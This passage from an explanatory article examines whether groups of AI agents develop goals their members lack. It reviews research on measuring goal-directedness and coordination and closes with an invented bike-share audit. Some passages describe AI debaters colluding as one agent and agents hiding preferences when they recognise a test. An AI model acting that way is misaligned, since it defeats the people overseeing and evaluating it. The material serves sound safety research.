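| Garden pays more | 0.26 | 0.66 | right |
| Kitchen pays more | 0.74 | 0.34 | left |

The simple model has one agent that turns whichever way brings the higher average reward. It makes the same choice as the pair in both rows, and would whatever the probabilities, because the critic's predictions equal the average rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. The pair is therefore an agent whose goal is reward, although neither part has that goal.

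Researchers have a standard method for using a diagram to tell whether a single agent has an incentive to influence something. Applied to the actor and the critic separately, it suggests that neither has an incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in. But together they steer the robot toward the better room, and someone who checked only the two parts would miss that. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested modeling the pair as one agent as a possible alternative, and the proof explains why this is legitimate.

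The result applies to changes to the world but not to changes to the critic, which has no counterpart in the simple model. The pair pursues reward only while the critic keeps learning. If the experimenter freezes the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.66 before swapping the rewards, the actor keeps turning right and earns 0.34 on average, instead of the 0.74 it could have earned.

### When a group can't form an agent

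Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be agents in this sense. Suppose each member follows a rule that stays the same however the rest of the system changes. Like a thermostat, a member may react to what it observes, but it never changes how it reacts. If the simple model also keeps every detail of what the group's decisions respond to, the group can't be a non-trivial agent, because combining rules that never adapt can't produce a group that adapts.

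The condition about detail matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a purchasing team always buys more in winter and when prices are low. If an observer records prices but not seasons, the team will seem to change its policy every December.

The theorem could help with safety methods that depend on AI agents not working together. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can tell which is right. The method fails if the debaters come to act as one agent with an aim other than finding the truth, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help rule this out. But the theorem is hard to apply to language models. A model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) usually stay fixed during a task, but the model can read that something has changed and choose a new plan. Whether the model is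 still following a fixed rule depends on what the researcher counts as its observations.

Members with the same goal may also fail to form one agent. In an example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both agents choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck with a payoff of 1. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose the option with a payoff of 2. The detailed model therefore allows two stable results while the simple model allows only one, so the simple model isn't valid.

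The pair does form a single agent if each member assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1. Copies of one AI model might make this assumption, since each can expect the other to reason the same way. So even if a developer knows that every member of a team has the same goal, the team's behavior also depends on what the members expect of one another.

### Five countries as agents

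Most real groups won't match a one-agent model exactly, but an approximate match may still be useful. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and was harmed by the world's total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new pollution levels.

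The simple model had five agents, one for each country. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, and the researchers tested it on 500 new changes. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The errors in the table are averages, added up over the five countries:

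| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make honest reporting each citizen's best choice. A country that votes this way is exactly an agent whose utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities, so the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

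Under median voting, each country adopts the middle vote. This result is more informative because nothing guaranteed in advance that the rule would make a country resemble an agent, and the model still removed 89% of the baseline's error. Under the third rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country. Each dictator has consistent preferences, but the next one drawn may have different preferences. Treating these countries as agents worked worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

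The baseline is easy to beat, since it ignores every change. A better comparison would be with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming that countries have preferences. The simulation also doesn't cover the second half of the two-part test. A VCG country's goal is a sum of its citizens' goals, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so it consists of things the citizens care about. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and deliberately kept it simple.

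### Measures designed for single agents

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. They designed their measures for single agents, but one can apply them to a group by treating all its members' actions as the choices of one system.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does, while an agent tries to reach a goal. The probability starts at 50%, then rises if treating the system as an agent predicts its behavior better and falls if treating it as a device does. In one test, a triangle moved around a grid containing four colored balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favored an agent by about 900 to 1. When it followed the walls, a simple rule about turning at walls predicted its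 path much better than a goal did.

The same comparison can be made for the theater group from earlier sections. One description is that the group is steering toward musicals. The other is that each agent fits its column to the other two, which may require no goal at all. But Orseau and colleagues gave their program only four possible goals, one for each balloon. An investigator who leaves the right goal off the list may wrongly conclude that a group is a device.

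MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice, the score is

average log of the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the actual choice − log(1 / number of options)

The prediction allows for mistakes, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to score well. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that goes toward it every time scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's movements equally well.

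MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it will look at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the outcome. This helps explain why means and ends are so easy to confuse. Suppose the theater's agents can affect ticket sales only through the number of musicals. They will seem to pursue musicals at least as strongly as ticket sales, even if they care only about sales. More data of the same kind won't reveal which goal they have. To find out, the manager has to open another route to high sales, as she did when plays began to sell equally well.

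The score also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Almost any consistent system looks fully goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. A system may score low because the researcher didn't think to measure the goal it was pursuing.

A third measure, from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separates effort from ability:

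goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimeters on average, and the agent measures well enough to reach 18 if it tries. If its towers average 17, it scores 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimeters it could have. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models and found that most didn't use their full abilities. The models measured blocks less carefully when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between lacking an ability and not using it is useful for groups. A team that fails to restore an outcome after a disturbance may not be pursuing it, or may be bad at restoring it.

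Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal they had given each model in its prompt. An unexpected group goal would not be in any prompt, so an investigator would have to guess it before measuring it.

Groups are also harder to analyze than single agents. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice race for the same cheese, and each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Calculations that take this into account quickly become too large. Even if the agents don't reason about each other, ten agents with five options each have nearly 10 million joint choices. A high score for the whole group also wouldn't show whether its members all wanted the same thing.

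### A statistical test of coordination

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test designed for groups from the start. It checks for synergy, which is information that several agents' behavior provides only when considered together. For example, suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Knowing one switch's position doesn't help us predict whether the light is on unless we also know the other's.

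In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they needed to react differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the game's instructions, the second added a personality for each agent, and the third also asked the agents to think about what the others might do.

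One of the tests compares the whole group with its members:

synergy = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A positive result means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do.

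The combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The test therefore provides little evidence about any particular group. A different test, applied to pairs of agents, found significant synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personalities, and 18% when agents also thought about one another.

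Riedl still concludes that the last prompt did the most to turn collections of agents into integrated groups. It was the only prompt with which the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error, and the agents given it also differed most consistently from one another. But these groups weren't significantly more successful at the game, and the evidence that synergy improved their performance was borderline.

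The experiment can't show that a group has a goal that its members lack, because every prompt told the agent that its goal was to help the group reach the mystery number. Synergy also doesn't show whether a group is pursuing anything, or what it is pursuing. The two light switches have as much synergy as two switches can, and they pursue nothing. Riedl notes that very simple systems can produce such patterns too. The test might help an investigator decide which groups to examine, but she would still have to intervene to find out whether they had goals.

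### Checking that no member holds the goal

All these methods concern the first half of the two-part test, whether the group has a goal. The second half requires evidence that no member holds that goal, and evidence of absence is harder to get.

The most direct check, used in the theater example, is to offer each member alone a choice between the suspected goal and an equally good alternative. Small leanings are worth looking for because interaction can amplify them, as it did in the naming game, but detecting them takes many trials. If an agent picks the suspected goal 55% of the time, an investigator needs nearly 800 trials for an 80% chance of telling this apart from a coin toss. The investigator should then repeat the test after showing the agent the group's messages.

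A preference in such a test isn't always a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model find its way through mazes. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. Keys may have distracted the model because they are so often useful, so these choices alone don't show that it wanted keys. An investigator could check by making the route with the key longer and seeing how many extra steps the model would take.

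A test could also miss a goal that exists. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with unwanted goals may behave well when that serves its purposes. An agent that recognized the test could hide its preference.

Investigators can also read what the agents write. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that being able to read the agents' messages and question them directly is an advantage of studying groups of language models. A statement such as "we should keep the warehouse full whatever it costs" would be good evidence that a member held the goal. But the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that no member held it, because an agent can act on a tendency without mentioning it. Large groups also produce too much text for people to read, so investigators may have to rely on another model to read it, as they did after the July 2026 incident, and that model can make mistakes.

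Researchers can read a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that look for particular information in a network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its destination, and the model's plans for several moves ahead. The model's activity held more of the map and longer plans before it reasoned in writing, and related more to the next move afterward. A probe applied only after the written reasoning could therefore miss a longer-term aim.

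The researchers in this experiment chose the destination, so they knew what to probe for. An investigator who suspects an unknown goal doesn't know this, and if a probe finds nothing, the goal may be absent or the probe may be testing for the wrong thing. Rajcic and Søgaard add that some researchers train probes on common examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the probes will work on others. If a group's target is stored in a shared file, as the theater's was, probing the members may find nothing even though the group has a goal.

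None of these checks can prove that no member holds the group's goal. They are more convincing together because, to pass them all, an agent would have to show no preference for the goal in its choices, writing or internal activity, both alone and with the group.

### An audit of an invented team

Suppose three AI agents run a city's bike-share program. The forecasting agent predicts how many bikes people will rent at each station and is scored only on accuracy. The truck agent moves bikes at night, and the discount agent offers riders credit for leaving bikes at particular stations. Both score points for placing bikes where the forecasts are high. Every morning, about 60% of the bikes are by the river, and people who live on the hill complain. The company asks an auditor whether the team has developed a goal of keeping bikes by the river.

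The auditor works with a copy of the team in a simulated city. This rules out one false positive, because in the real city an employee could be sending bikes to the river by hand. Before she starts, she also chooses which outcomes to test. If she tracked 200 outcomes and counted any that seemed to recover at the 5% significance level, about ten would pass by chance.

She first moves most of the bikes to the hill. Two weeks later, 58% are back by the river. This looks like steering, but a truck that made the same deliveries every night would produce the same result. So she writes down what three explanations predict for this change and two others. The table gives the share of bikes by the river two weeks after each change:

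| Change | Aim: bikes by the river | Aim: rentals | Fixed delivery routine | Copy of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff move bikes to the hill | 60% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| The truck breaks down | 60% | 60% | 35% | 56% |
| Riders move to the hill | 60% | 25% | 60% | 29% |

When the truck broke down, the discount agent raised the credit for leaving bikes by the river, and the team still reached the same outcome. This counts against the fixed-routine model. But when the riders moved to the hill, the bikes ended up there too. The model that treats rentals as the team's goal is off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the model that treats bikes by the river as the goal and 18 for the fixed-routine model. Putting bikes by the river was only a means to rentals, so an auditor who stopped after the second change would have reported the wrong goal.

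The agents' messages could also have misled her. Before the riders moved, the discount agent wrote "the river needs bikes" hundreds of times, which sounds like a preference, but after they moved it wrote the same thing about the hill.

She then checks whether any member is pursuing rentals. She gives the truck agent a high forecast for a station behind a locked gate, where nobody can rent a bike. She tells the agent that the forecast is wrong but will still count toward its score. In 388 of 400 trials, it sends bikes there anyway. The discount agent does much the same. If either had cared mainly about rentals, it would have sent the bikes elsewhere. Real language models might not behave this way. A capable model could easily guess what the forecasts are for and start to care about rentals itself, and the goal would then belong to a member.

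The forecasting agent has to choose between two equally accurate forecasts, one of which will lead to more rentals. It picks the forecast that leads to more rentals in 408 of 800 trials, or 51%. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the agent could have a slight preference for more rentals, but not a strong one. The auditor repeats the tests with each agent's messages from the joint run and gets similar results. The auditor also probes the agents' internal activity and finds no sign that any of them distinguishes rentals from its own target, but gives this little weight because nobody has tried the probes on such a task.

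Finally, she freezes the forecasts and moves the riders again, but this time the bikes stay by the river. To pursue rentals, the team therefore depends on the forecasting agent's learning, just as the actor depends on the critic.

The auditor reports that the team is steering toward rentals and that she found no member with that goal. The company wanted rentals, so this is good news, but the team would pursue something else if the forecasting agent predicted something else. If the company asked it to predict late fees because they bring in more money, the other two agents would start placing bikes where people tend to return them late. The forecasting agent would still care only about accuracy and the other two only about high forecasts, so testing them one at a time would not reveal a goal of collecting late fees.
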